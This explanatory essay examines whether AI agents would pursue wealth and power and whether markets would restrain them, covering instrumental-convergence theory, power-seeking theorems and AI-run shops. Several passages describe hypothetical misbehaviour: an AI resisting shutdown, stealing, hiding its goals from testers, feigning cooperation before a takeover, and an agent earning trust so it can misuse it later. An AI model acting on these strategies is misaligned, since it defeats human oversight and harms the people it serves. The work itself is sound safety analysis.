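# Would an intelligent machine seek wealth and power first, and would market competition keep AI agents benign?

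## What is the claim, and which kinds of competition are at stake?

Some writers on AI safety hold that a capable new artificial intelligence would gather money and political influence before pursuing its actual goal, because both help with almost any goal. They add that such a system might cheat, coerce or injure people while seeking wealth, and that market competition might not stop it. Others answer that markets already restrain many selfish actors. A seller who cheats loses customers to honest rivals, and so would a machine that cheated its customers.

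A reader can accept that an AI would seek wealth without accepting that markets would keep it benign, or the reverse. An AI might seek wealth and get it by honest trade, as most shopkeepers do. Markets might also fail to restrain an AI that doesn't seek wealth. For example, a faulty pricing program can overcharge thousands of people even if wealth isn't one of its goals.

### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting in the world, for example by writing code, buying or selling. A program that compares flights, pays for one and rebooks when the airline cancels is an agent in this sense, but a program that only looks up the price of a flight is not.

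An agent is benign if it does no serious harm to people outside the deal and neither cheats nor overpowers those inside it. The travel program can drive a hard bargain with a hotel and still be benign, but not if it threatens the hotel with a hundred fake reviews. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. The travel program would be misaligned if training had left it with the goal of making as many bookings as possible, including trips nobody asked for. An AI that does exactly what its user intends can still do harm, for example if the user is a swindler.

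An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a student might save money for a car to get to a job across town. Money is nearly always an instrumental goal. Money and political influence are both forms of power, which means the range and value of the outcomes an agent can bring about.

Three more terms come from economics. Perfect competition is a market with so many equal sellers that none can set the price and none earns more than its costs, which include an ordinary return on the money invested. Wheat farming comes close, because a farmer who asks a little more than the going price sells nothing. Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a seller in the market, earned from something rivals cannot copy. The only café inside a busy railway station earns it. An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside the deal, such as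 the noise of a nightclub. Competition from a second club across the road would not reduce the noise, because guests do not leave a club over its neighbours' lost sleep.

### Three kinds of competition

This debate involves three kinds of competition. AI agents compete for trade in markets, companies compete to sell AI, and powerful AIs might one day compete with one another for land, energy, computers and control. An argument that works for one kind can fail for another.

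Trade between AI agents, or between agents and people, is the situation closest to an economics textbook. Since April 2026 an AI agent called Luna has run a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI systems manage businesses. Luna asked $48 for a history book that normally costs $25, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), and such prices probably reduced the shop's sales. After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, and its starting budget of $100,000 had fallen to a little over $60,000. Shoppers put pressure on such an agent when they can buy the same book elsewhere. But the AI itself cost about $20,000 too, which Andon Labs owes to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models behind Luna. Anthropic earns this fee whether or not the shop sells any books. A shop owner who keeps losing money may eventually switch to another developer's model,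 so some of the pressure reaches the developer, but slowly and indirectly.

Companies that sell AI compete partly on speed. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, pointed out that if whoever deploys the most effective AI earliest can dominate everyone slower, more careful developers may never get to deploy theirs. Even if nobody hurries, he added, more projects make it more likely that containment fails in at least one of them. For example, if each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 5 per cent with a single project to about 40 per cent with ten (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). The rise would be smaller if projects shared methods, because their failures would not be independent. Competition between bakeries protects customers because anyone sold stale bread can go next door. Having nine careful AI developers does not protect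 a stranger harmed by a tenth developer's system in this way, because the harm is an externality, falling on someone who was never any developer's customer.

Contests between powerful AIs are different again, because there may be no court above the contestants and no customer whose money they need. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) replies that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs with abilities as broad as a person's) might check one another in this way and still act as an unchecked government towards humans. Similarly, at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European states negotiated rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler had a seat.

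Sotala doubted for a related reason that people could play AIs with conflicting goals against each other, since humans might be harmed in the conflict. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the problem is the AIs' goals. It concedes that if developers could make one AI in ten good, building a great many might let the good ones strike a deal on humanity's behalf. But it considers even that success rate far out of reach, and extra AIs do not help if none of them cares about people.

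King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports the opposite view. Hector Zenil and his colleagues hold that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently general AI, so they prefer a diverse ecosystem of AIs with different goals and values to a single system under supposedly perfect control. Their case relies on a comparison with natural ecosystems, which is not wholly reassuring because a stable ecosystem can be bad for a particular species. Diversity protects people only if some of the systems have goals that favour people and enough power to act on them. Shoppers don't depend on either condition, because they can withhold their money and the legal system protects it.

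### How the debate began

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design already familiar from microeconomics, the study of how individuals and firms choose. He set out the consequences in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. He wrote that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that persist unless designers explicitly counteract them, including a drive to acquire resources. His example in a talk that March, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess-playing robot that would steal resources and resist being unplugged.

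In Omohundro's account, competition already pushes an agent to act like a "rational economic agent", because rivals can take money from an agent whose choices are inconsistent. Rational here means consistent and effective in pursuing a goal. A swindler can be rational in this sense, so this kind of pressure makes an agent more capable without making it more benign.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea and named it instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. He credited Omohundro but found the word "drive" misleading, since people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling a drive to do it. His boldest conclusions concern a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that faces no serious rival. He was much more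 cautious about agents competing with others of similar power. Such agents may not find it worthwhile to gather further resources, he wrote, and strategic considerations complicate their reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Bostrom also warned against trusting an agent that behaves well only because good behaviour currently serves its goal, since it would harm people as soon as that served the goal better. This warning applies to the hope that markets would keep AI agents benign, because a market gives a seller the same sort of reason to behave well.

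Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute disagreed about competition among AIs. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012), a humorous post on the web forum LessWrong, later proposed an "ecology" of superintelligences with conflicting goals that had agreed to live by Enlightenment values. Armstrong replied in about 2014 that people at the institute disagreed about whether such an ecology would make good AIs behave badly or bad ones behave well. He wrote that the split "matches our political opinions on free markets and competition", so he thought it probably revealed little about AI. The reader countered that a benevolent monarch might do better than dispersed power, but that benevolent people are seldom the ones who try hardest to become monarchs. Armstrong's remark is an aside in a comment thread, and he didn't say how many people held each view,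 but it is a fair warning that people can rely on their general opinions about markets instead of evidence about AI.

Economists later studied the question with models whose assumptions critics can inspect. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) treated controlling a superintelligence as a version of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting an employee or contractor to serve the interests of whoever hired them. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) asked whether competition between profit-seeking firms would keep AI working for people. In their model, the answer depends on transparency, meaning how well buyers can tell in advance what an AI will do.

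### What AI agents can do commercially in late 2026

Both halves of the claim concern systems more capable than any now operating in business. AI agents in late 2026 can run a vending machine at a profit and a small shop at a loss, but they still rely on human support in both cases.

AI agents have quickly become better at running businesses. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a report on the French site Developpez, recounts how every model failed when Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, a simulated year of running vending machines, in late 2024. The best of them e-mailed the FBI about a financial cybercrime in progress. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 passed the human benchmark, and by the end of that year leading models were making money from a real machine in Anthropic's offices. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, a platform that gives agents e-mail, a telephone, banking, web browsers and secure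 computers so that they can run whole companies. It is available to outside customers as a research preview with a waiting list. Most of this record comes from Andon Labs, which has a product to promote but has been open about its losses.

Luna's shop shows how much an agent can now do. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how Luna, with internet access and a company credit card, chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off, and arranged rubbish collection and a burglar alarm. It also handles the bookkeeping, prices and staff rota. But Andon Labs signed the lease, at $7,500 a month, and is the staff's legal employer. A monitoring system compares Luna's conduct with its instructions and alerts the company to breaches. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts while Luna lost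 track of its own attendance policy. Luna recommended dismissal only after the company prompted it to search its memory, and humans then reviewed the decision and carried it out. According to etailment, the company also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

Starting a business from nothing is harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs come up with their own businesses and compete for real profit. Eight of the businesses on the benchmark's page, including a printer of funeral programmes and a translation service, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. These results are far from the fortune described in the claim, although the vending results were just as poor in 2024.

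Agents also buy goods. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic let Claude negotiate for 69 of its employees in a classified-ads market, where the agents closed 186 deals for real goods worth about $4,000 with no human intervention. Meta and OpenAI offer agents that shop for customers. The Business Times' *How do you sell to an AI shopper?* cites an Adobe report that traffic to US retail sites from AI sources grew by 393 per cent in 2026, and a Morgan Stanley forecast that "agent-influenced" spending might reach $385 billion, a fifth of US online retail, by 2030. Both are loose measures of buying by agents, because the first counts visits and the second can include purchases that people make themselves.

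Sellers are responding anyway. One family-owned cabinet retailer paid $15,000 to make its website easier for agents to read, while Amazon blocks some shopping agents altogether. According to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026), Walmart and the e-commerce platform BigCommerce are bringing AI shopping agents to retailers' own sites so that outside chatbots do not take over the conversation with the customer.

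## Why would a machine with some other goal want money and power?

Omohundro's argument concerns agents whose job has nothing to do with money, such as his chess-playing robot, rather than agents that gather money as their job, such as one that runs a shop. His critics mostly accept that money would be useful to a machine like the chess robot, but they dispute whether it would pursue money and how far it would go to get it.

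### The chess robot

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot judges every action by how many wins it expects to follow. It needs computing power to run its chess program, and money buys more computing power, as well as chess books and lessons from tutors. So the robot has a reason to want money, even though its builders never mentioned it. It also has a reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. Having more than it needs does no harm, since it can leave the surplus unused.

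The robot has a similar reason to stay switched on, because it wins no games while it is off. Omohundro (2016) reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends. The robot would also resist an engineer who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But Omohundro suggested that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products. Wealth could therefore help the robot protect its goal as well as pursue it.

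Omohundro pointed out that the robot values only wins, so a stolen dollar is worth as much to it as an earned one. He concluded that it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. But a robot that expects the guards to stop it has no reason to rob the bank. In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), Omohundro wrote that an agent would trade, manipulate, steal or dominate depending on how strong it judged the other side to be. If neither side can overpower the other, both have a reason to keep the peace, because fighting would waste their resources. Whether the robot pays its tutor or robs him might therefore depend on how well the city is policed.

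Omohundro also considered forbidding the crimes one at a time, but the robot would still want money. If a designer made it averse to coming within ten feet of a cash machine, it might rob people slightly further away. If the designer forbade it to take things by force, it might hire somebody else to take them.

The reasoning also applies to agents other than machines, and Omohundro attributed the same drives to rational animals, people, corporations and political groups with simple goals. A company that cares only about selling shoes still wants cash, credit and influence over the tariff on leather. Most people have many goals at once, including the welfare of others, and the law restrains many of those who don't care about anyone else. Omohundro wanted machines to have cooperative goals too, and to be restrained by laws with some means of enforcement.

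How much money and power an agent wants depends on its goal. Omohundro expected extra computing power to help an already capable agent less than a simple one, and to stop helping once the agent made perfect choices. But the chess robot can always use more resources, because it can always win another game. A robot built to win a single tournament would have much less use for a second million dollars.

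### From useful resources to catastrophe

Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. Money fits the definition fairly well, because it would help a chess robot, a cancer researcher and a poet, although it would help none of them on a desert island.

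The definition does not mention harm. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supplied the steps from seeking power to catastrophe. He set out six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, business strategy and persuasion. These systems make plans and understand what they could do with power over people.
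2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and have a large impact, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
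6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Such estimates are sensitive to small changes in the probability of each step. Six steps at 60 per cent each give about 5 per cent (0.6<sup>6</sup>), while six at 70 per cent each give about 12 per cent (0.7<sup>6</sup>). The 60 and 70 per cent figures are illustrative, not Carlsmith's own.

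Instrumental convergence matters most to Carlsmith's premises about building safe systems and about deployed systems seeking power. If power helps with nearly every goal, developers will struggle to find useful goals that give an AI no reason to seek it. Carlsmith compared a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or resist the cleanup, whereas the AI would work against the people trying to contain it. His argument does not require one AI to dominate the world, so the existence of many AIs would not refute it.

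### A mathematical test

Carlsmith also wrote that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asked whether anything more than a definition supports the claim. He used decision trees, which are diagrams of the choices and chance events that lead to different final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, and so gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. He defines an agent as having more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

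A utility function represents the agent's goals by giving each outcome a number between 0 and 1 according to how much the agent values it. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random under three conditions. Swapping the values of any two outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is, so that the draw favors no outcome over another. The draw must not rule out any pattern of values. There must be no chance of drawing an agent that values all outcomes equally, because such an agent has no real goal.

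Suppose an empty plot of land will become a park, a school or a car park, with a one-in-three chance of each. A seat on the planning committee would let an agent veto one use, leaving the other two with a one-in-two chance each. Money for a campaign would let it raise the chance of one use to three in five, leaving the others with a one-in-five chance each. Full control would let it choose the use. The table gives the expected utility of each position for three agents with different goals. The odds for the veto and the campaign come from one of Tarsney's proofs, with the number of outcomes set to three.

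| Value the agent places on the three uses | No influence | Veto | Campaign | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All three agents prefer the veto or the campaign to having no influence, and Tarsney's strongest positive result explains why. Suppose a stronger position offers every lottery that a weaker one does, with room to shift the probabilities a little in every direction. From the stronger position, the agent can take the weaker position's best lottery and move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The new lottery is better, so any agent that cares about the outcome will choose the stronger position, and would even accept a small enough risk of something bad to get it.

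Tarsney suggested that money, energy and computing power might widen an agent's choices. He admitted this is an idealisation, since it assumes these resources help with every goal. Survival fits that assumption better, because an agent that no longer exists cannot affect anything.

A position may instead add options in only some directions. Suppose one choice always leads to the park, while another lets the agent pick the park or the school. Agents that prefer the school take the second choice. Agents that prefer the park are indifferent between the two choices and, in Tarsney's model, take each with equal probability. Ignoring exact ties in value, a random agent therefore takes the wider choice three times in four. Tarsney proved that whenever one set of lotteries contains all of another plus others, a random agent is more likely than not, but not certain, to choose the larger set.

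He also defined power without regard to which outcomes the agent controls, so choosing between a park and a school counts the same as choosing between a school and a car park. On this definition, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the wider range as the narrower one, but sometimes the two are equally likely. If the wider range also leaves room in every direction, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.

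The negative result concerns choices such as the one between the veto and the campaign. The hard-to-please agent prefers the campaign because it wants to make one good outcome more likely, while the easy-to-please agent prefers the veto because it only needs to avoid one bad outcome. Nobody can predict which a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proved that any definition of power either leaves some pairs of positions unranked or fails to predict what a random agent would choose. This limits what the theory can predict about business, where nearly every choice involves a trade-off. For example, the theory does not rank spending cash on lobbying against spending the same cash on a factory.

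Full control, by contrast, is worth 1 to all three agents, because an agent that can choose any outcome can choose its favourite. Tarsney showed that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. His theory therefore predicts more about an AI that has a good chance of getting such power, although what the AI must give up or risk to get it still matters. Suppose that a failed attempt to gain full control leads to the agent's worst outcome. The hard-to-please agent would give up its campaign to make the attempt if the chance of success were above 60 per cent. The easy-to-please agent would need more than 80 per cent, and if it already had the veto it would gain nothing by trying.

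Tarsney drew a similar contrast between possible futures. If AIs live in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking it is risky, convergence may predict little about them. So capable rivals could make a power grab less tempting, even without a market to punish cheating. They would do less to discourage small, low-risk gains, such as a larger bank balance.

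One agent can gain power without another losing it. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends order pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. He thought power becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and refuse to defer. A chess robot that buys a book from a willing seller is closer to the friends, but two robots that want the same computers are competing.

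### The older theorems

Earlier proofs made narrower assumptions than Tarsney's. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between separate regions of the universe and adds up the value it places on each region. They proved that an agent that doesn't care about a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so leaves more to use elsewhere, after costs. An agent that cares somewhat will still do so if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose in that region. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) assumed an agent that moves between a fixed number of states, collects a reward in each and gives less weight to later rewards. They considered every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states, and found that at least as many reassignments favour moving to states with more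 options as favour moving to states with fewer. The agent cannot leave the state of being shut down, so shutdown is its best choice only if its rewards follow an unusual pattern. Tarsney's proofs require neither separate regions nor rewards that add up over time, but they do assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

### Would an agent pursue whatever is useful?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objected that some definitions of power make the claim true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. Tarsney conceded that his first results are elementary but thought they mattered because they imply that agents would take risks to gain power.

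Gallow also argued that if we know almost nothing about an agent's desires, we can infer very little about what it would do. According to Thorstad, he found only a few general tendencies: to keep options open, to keep one's present goals and to leave less to chance. Overpowering people is not among them, and might even close off options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. Holding cash keeps options open, so Gallow's objection is weaker against the modest claim that an AI would like some money in reserve.

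Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power may be useful for an agent's goals, the second is that the agent may pursue it, and the third is that the agent may pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim supports the argument for catastrophe, and the first two do not imply it. Thorstad finds money useful and hopes to receive his salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most of them would not enjoy it.

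Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue money and power because they are useful therefore depends on what else the agent values. Omohundro's chess robot has no scruples because he gave it none. A defender of the argument can reply that a real AI may have weaker scruples than Thorstad's, or scruples with gaps that a clever agent would find. Thorstad accepts that AIs will be misaligned to some degree, but he denies that every degree of misalignment is dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

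To support his view, Thorstad used a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, whether it would do this. It answered that it would not, and that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is good evidence that language models interpret instructions less literally than the chess robot would, but weaker evidence of how they would act, because a model gives up nothing by refusing an imaginary crime in a chat.

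Thorstad objects that Turner's theorem counts possible goals regardless of how likely an AI is to have them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent would tend to enter it and stay there. In that case, either developers have an easy way to make an AI harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

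Tarsney's random agent faces a similar difficulty, and he acknowledged that he had not shown the goals of real AIs to be anything like random. But he pointed out that if we know nothing about an agent's values, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it, so ignorance is no reason for optimism. He added that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be worrying. Thorstad could accept a 50 per cent chance of some degree of power-seeking and still deny that it leads to catastrophe.

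His objections are much stronger against the prediction of catastrophe than against the idea that an AI would seek wealth. A machine might stop far short of ruling the world and still overcharge its customers or bribe an inspector, as ordinary firms sometimes do.

### What might training teach?

Developers shape an AI's goals through training rather than drawing them at random. Training could make an AI either more or less inclined to gather resources.

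Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing long tasks. The agent will probably finish more often when it has obtained extra time, computing power, money or permission to use other systems. Training would then strengthen the habit of obtaining these things across many kinds of task. Simple systems have already learned such habits. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Keys had been a means to an end, much like money, but the agent had learned to pursue them for their own sake. Another agent learned to harvest trees as quickly as possible where trees were plentiful, then destroyed the forest when moved to new surroundings.

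Thorstad thinks that such mistakes become rarer as developers train more capable systems in a wider range of situations. A language model can explain why collecting keys without opening the chests is pointless. But a gambler can explain why he should go home and still keep gambling, so the model's explanation does not show what it would do.

Developers can also train an agent to stay within bounds by penalising it for exceeding its budget and rewarding it for asking permission or for stopping when the job is done. Thorstad proposed a more general safeguard. The agent estimates the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, then multiplies the act's value by that probability or by its square. Suppose a ruthless plan has a value of 100 and a probability of 0.1, and a modest plan has a value of 20 and a probability of 0.99. Multiplying by the probability reduces the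 ruthless plan to 10 and the modest one to 19.8, so the agent chooses the modest plan. If the ruthless plan had a value of 10,000, however, it would win even with the squared probability, by 100 to 19.6. Thorstad's alternative, ignoring every act below some minimum probability, would still exclude it.

A general test like this leaves fewer gaps than Omohundro's rule about cash machines, but it works only if the agent estimates people's judgements accurately. An agent may do so in training and fail in a new situation. Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of building safe systems covers such failures, because it concerns how an AI would behave in every situation it encounters after deployment. Testing may not reveal the problem in advance, and Thorstad acknowledges that misaligned goals can be hard to detect, since an agent that wanted to disempower people would have good reason not to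 tell them.

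## Would it go for wealth and political influence first?

An AI could want money without seeking it first. A medical student wants a good salary, but she trains first and borrows to pay for it. "First" might mean that an AI would seek money before any other instrumental goal, or only that it would seek money before doing much to pursue its final goal. The best-known stories of machines growing rich fit the second meaning better, because in most of them the machine does something else before it seeks money.

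### Stories that begin with money

An AI might seek money first simply to pay for its electricity. The physicist Antony Garrett Lisi gave this reason in *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, his answer to the website Edge's 2015 question about thinking machines. He expected the first machines with superhuman intelligence to be expensive and to use enormous amounts of power, so "they'll need to earn money to survive". He compared them to corporations, which act without love or care for people but mostly obey the law and sell useful things. Trading programs were already competing on the world's exchanges, and Lisi thought machines would gradually take over other company decisions too. He expected them to follow the rules and serve customers well, "at least for a while".

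An expensive machine that earns nothing will probably run short of electricity before long. That gives its owner a reason to put it to work, but the machine itself has a reason to earn money only if nobody else pays its bills. Luna, the shopkeeping agent, has no such reason, because Andon Labs pays its bills. Lisi also thought that governments, rather than companies, would probably operate the first superintelligent machines, which he considered much more dangerous because governments make their own laws. But in that case taxpayers would pay for the electricity, and the machine would not need to earn money.

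The physicist Max Tegmark told a much longer story at the start of his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The magazine Nautilus published it as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas, a secretive team in a technology company, build an AI called Prometheus that is better at programming AI systems than at anything else. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by nightfall it is good enough to start making money, which is phase 2 of their plan.

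Prometheus begins with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online chores such as transcribing recordings. Each dollar the Omegas spend on rented computers brings in more than two dollars, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the Omegas' money grows eightfold each day. They soon reach about $1 million a day and can't earn more without attracting attention, so they move on to animated films and series. These bring in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months.

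The profits pay for data centres and for new technology, which the Omegas sell through companies that appear unconnected. Within a year they add news channels that lose money on purpose to gain the public's trust. The channels start to persuade the public only after about two years. Parties that share the Omegas' programme then win elections in one country after another, and an alliance of the team's companies takes over most of the work of governments.

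In this story, self-improvement comes first, then money, and much later political influence. People choose that order. Prometheus supplies the plans, including advice on whom to bribe, but the Omegas keep it off the internet. They give up computer games, which had looked like the obvious next product, because a game running on customers' machines might let Prometheus escape. So the story is about what ambitious people might do with a superhuman assistant, and gives little reason to think the assistant would want money for itself. It also depends on Prometheus having no rival, since a second such system on Mechanical Turk would have quickly pushed down the price of transcription.

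Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a scenario in which the AI acts for itself. Bostrom lists six skills that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and doing economically productive work. Productive work brings in money, which can buy influence, services and hardware. In his scenario, the AI first becomes better than its makers at designing AI and improves itself. It then prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly only when it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

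Money matters less in Bostrom's scenario than in Tegmark's. An AI that can break into computers and persuade officials doesn't need money to rent the computers or bribe the officials. Bostrom's AI might earn money while preparing in secret, but it could skip that step if its other skills were good enough.

### Other opening moves

An AI might seek computing power before money, because computing power is one of the main things it would buy. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis predicted in 2015 that thinking machines would be "hungry for power—both physical and computational". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, quotes him in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. A machine that already runs in a data centre might get extra processors by asking its operator for them, or by using idle ones without permission. It would need money if the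 operator charged for every hour of use.

If an AI mainly lacked skill, as Prometheus did on Friday morning, it would improve itself first. But improvement also uses resources. Thomas Dietterich, another computer scientist in the MIRI collection, divided an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, into four steps. A system has to experiment on the world, discover simplifying structures in what it finds, design new computing methods, and give the resulting systems the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Dietterich thought that only the last step was dangerous, and that engineers could easily limit the resources a new system gets, as they do whenever they test a new device. If such limits held, an ambitious AI might have to find money or computers before it could improve much, though the limits would slow it less if it could improve by writing better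 programs for the machines it already had.

An AI could also begin by being useful. Suppose a company's purchasing agent secretly moves $5,000 into an account of its own. If an auditor finds the account, the company will probably switch the agent off, and the agent will lose opportunities worth far more than $5,000. If it buys well for a year instead, the company may give it a bigger budget and access to more systems. For any AI that people watch closely and can easily replace, earning trust would be a better first step than hoarding money. But an agent that was only waiting for a chance to misuse that trust would buy just as well during that year as an honest one.

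The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, also in the MIRI collection, expected artificial minds to start with the motives of the organisations and people who use them. An AI working for a company would then seek money for the company from its first day. It would behave much as Lisi predicted, although it would have no use of its own for the money.

An AI with a limited task, such as booking one flight, might simply do it, since a fortune would be little help. But Bostrom argued that even a limited goal might not limit an AI's appetite for resources. In his example, which the economist Joshua Gans discusses in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, an AI must make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted them correctly, so it might use more and more resources to check. That would follow if the AI's goal included no penalty for using resources.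 With even a small penalty for each recount, the AI would eventually stop, because another recount would reduce its doubt too little to justify the penalty.

The choice between these moves depends mainly on whether human institutions still enforce property rights. Money is a claim on things other people own, so its value depends on their willingness to honour it. As long as courts and police protect property, even against a capable AI, buying a data centre is much easier than seizing one. The AI would then need money for almost anything its owner did not provide. It would also need a person or company to hold the money, because banks and landlords want a legal signatory, such as Andon Labs in Luna's case.

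If property rights collapsed, money would lose most of its use, and an AI would do better to secure electricity, computers and some means of defending them. Money would also be of little use to an AI so strong that no police force could stop it, since it could take what it wanted. The case for seeking wealth first is therefore strongest for an AI of moderate power, which can earn more than it costs but can't get away with large-scale theft.

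Political influence is most valuable while governments are strong, because they decide who may own what. But an AI might not need money to gain influence. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) retells an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which scientists accidentally create a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt offers to solve America's problems in exchange for a 100-year lease on Ohio, and threatens to take its knowledge to China if the government refuses. Later it rescues the economy in return for supreme executive power. It doesn't need to make political donations because it has something the government badly wants and can't get elsewhere. The government could have asked for better terms if several equally intelligent yogurts had been competing to help it.

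### Gans's paperclip maker

Gans used an economic model to ask whether an AI with an ordinary goal would gather power at all. His example was Bostrom's AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. He adapted Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's model of a "jungle" economy, in which the strong can take everything from anyone weaker. Most economic models instead assume that people get things by trading and can't just take them.

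*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* models a world where people differ in strength and each owns some resources. If the AI is stronger than everyone and can always turn more resources into paperclips, it takes everything. But it starts with no resources or strength. It has to spend resources to become stronger, so it compares the resources needed for each increase in strength with what it could then take.

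Suppose there are 100 people, ranked from weakest to strongest, who each have one unit of resources. An AI must use *n*²/400 units in total to become strong enough to rob the weakest *n* people. Robbing all 100 then uses 25 units and leaves the AI with 75. The AI has no reason to stop early, because even the last person yields one unit and requires only about half a unit more. Now suppose that better policing quadruples the resources needed, to *n*²/100 units. Robbing everyone would use up the entire gain. The AI does best by stopping at the fiftieth person, where it takes 50 units, uses 25 and keeps 25. These figures are illustrative, but they follow Gans's condition for a complete takeover, that the AI must gain more from each increase in strength than it uses to achieve it.

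The AI must also have the resources for each increase before it collects the proceeds. In Gans's model, this means the first step must require no resources. He noted that philosophers usually suppose an AI would get its initial resources by persuading people or trading services with them. So even an AI that intended to rob people later might start with honest work.

So far the model allows the takeover that Bostrom feared. Gans then added two assumptions about how an AI improves itself. The first is that it can do so only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, much as a company sets up a research department. The other is that it needs an AI specialised in gathering power if it is to become more powerful. The rest of his argument goes as follows:

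1. People have a control problem with an AI when its goals differ from theirs, it wants resources that they hold, and it is stronger than they are.
2. The paperclip AI would have exactly this problem with an AI whose goal was power. The new AI would use everything it could get, including the paperclip AI's own resources, to become more powerful.
3. The paperclip AI is superintelligent, so it foresees this. Without the power-gathering AI it makes some paperclips, and with it none.
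4. It therefore leaves the power-gathering AI switched off.

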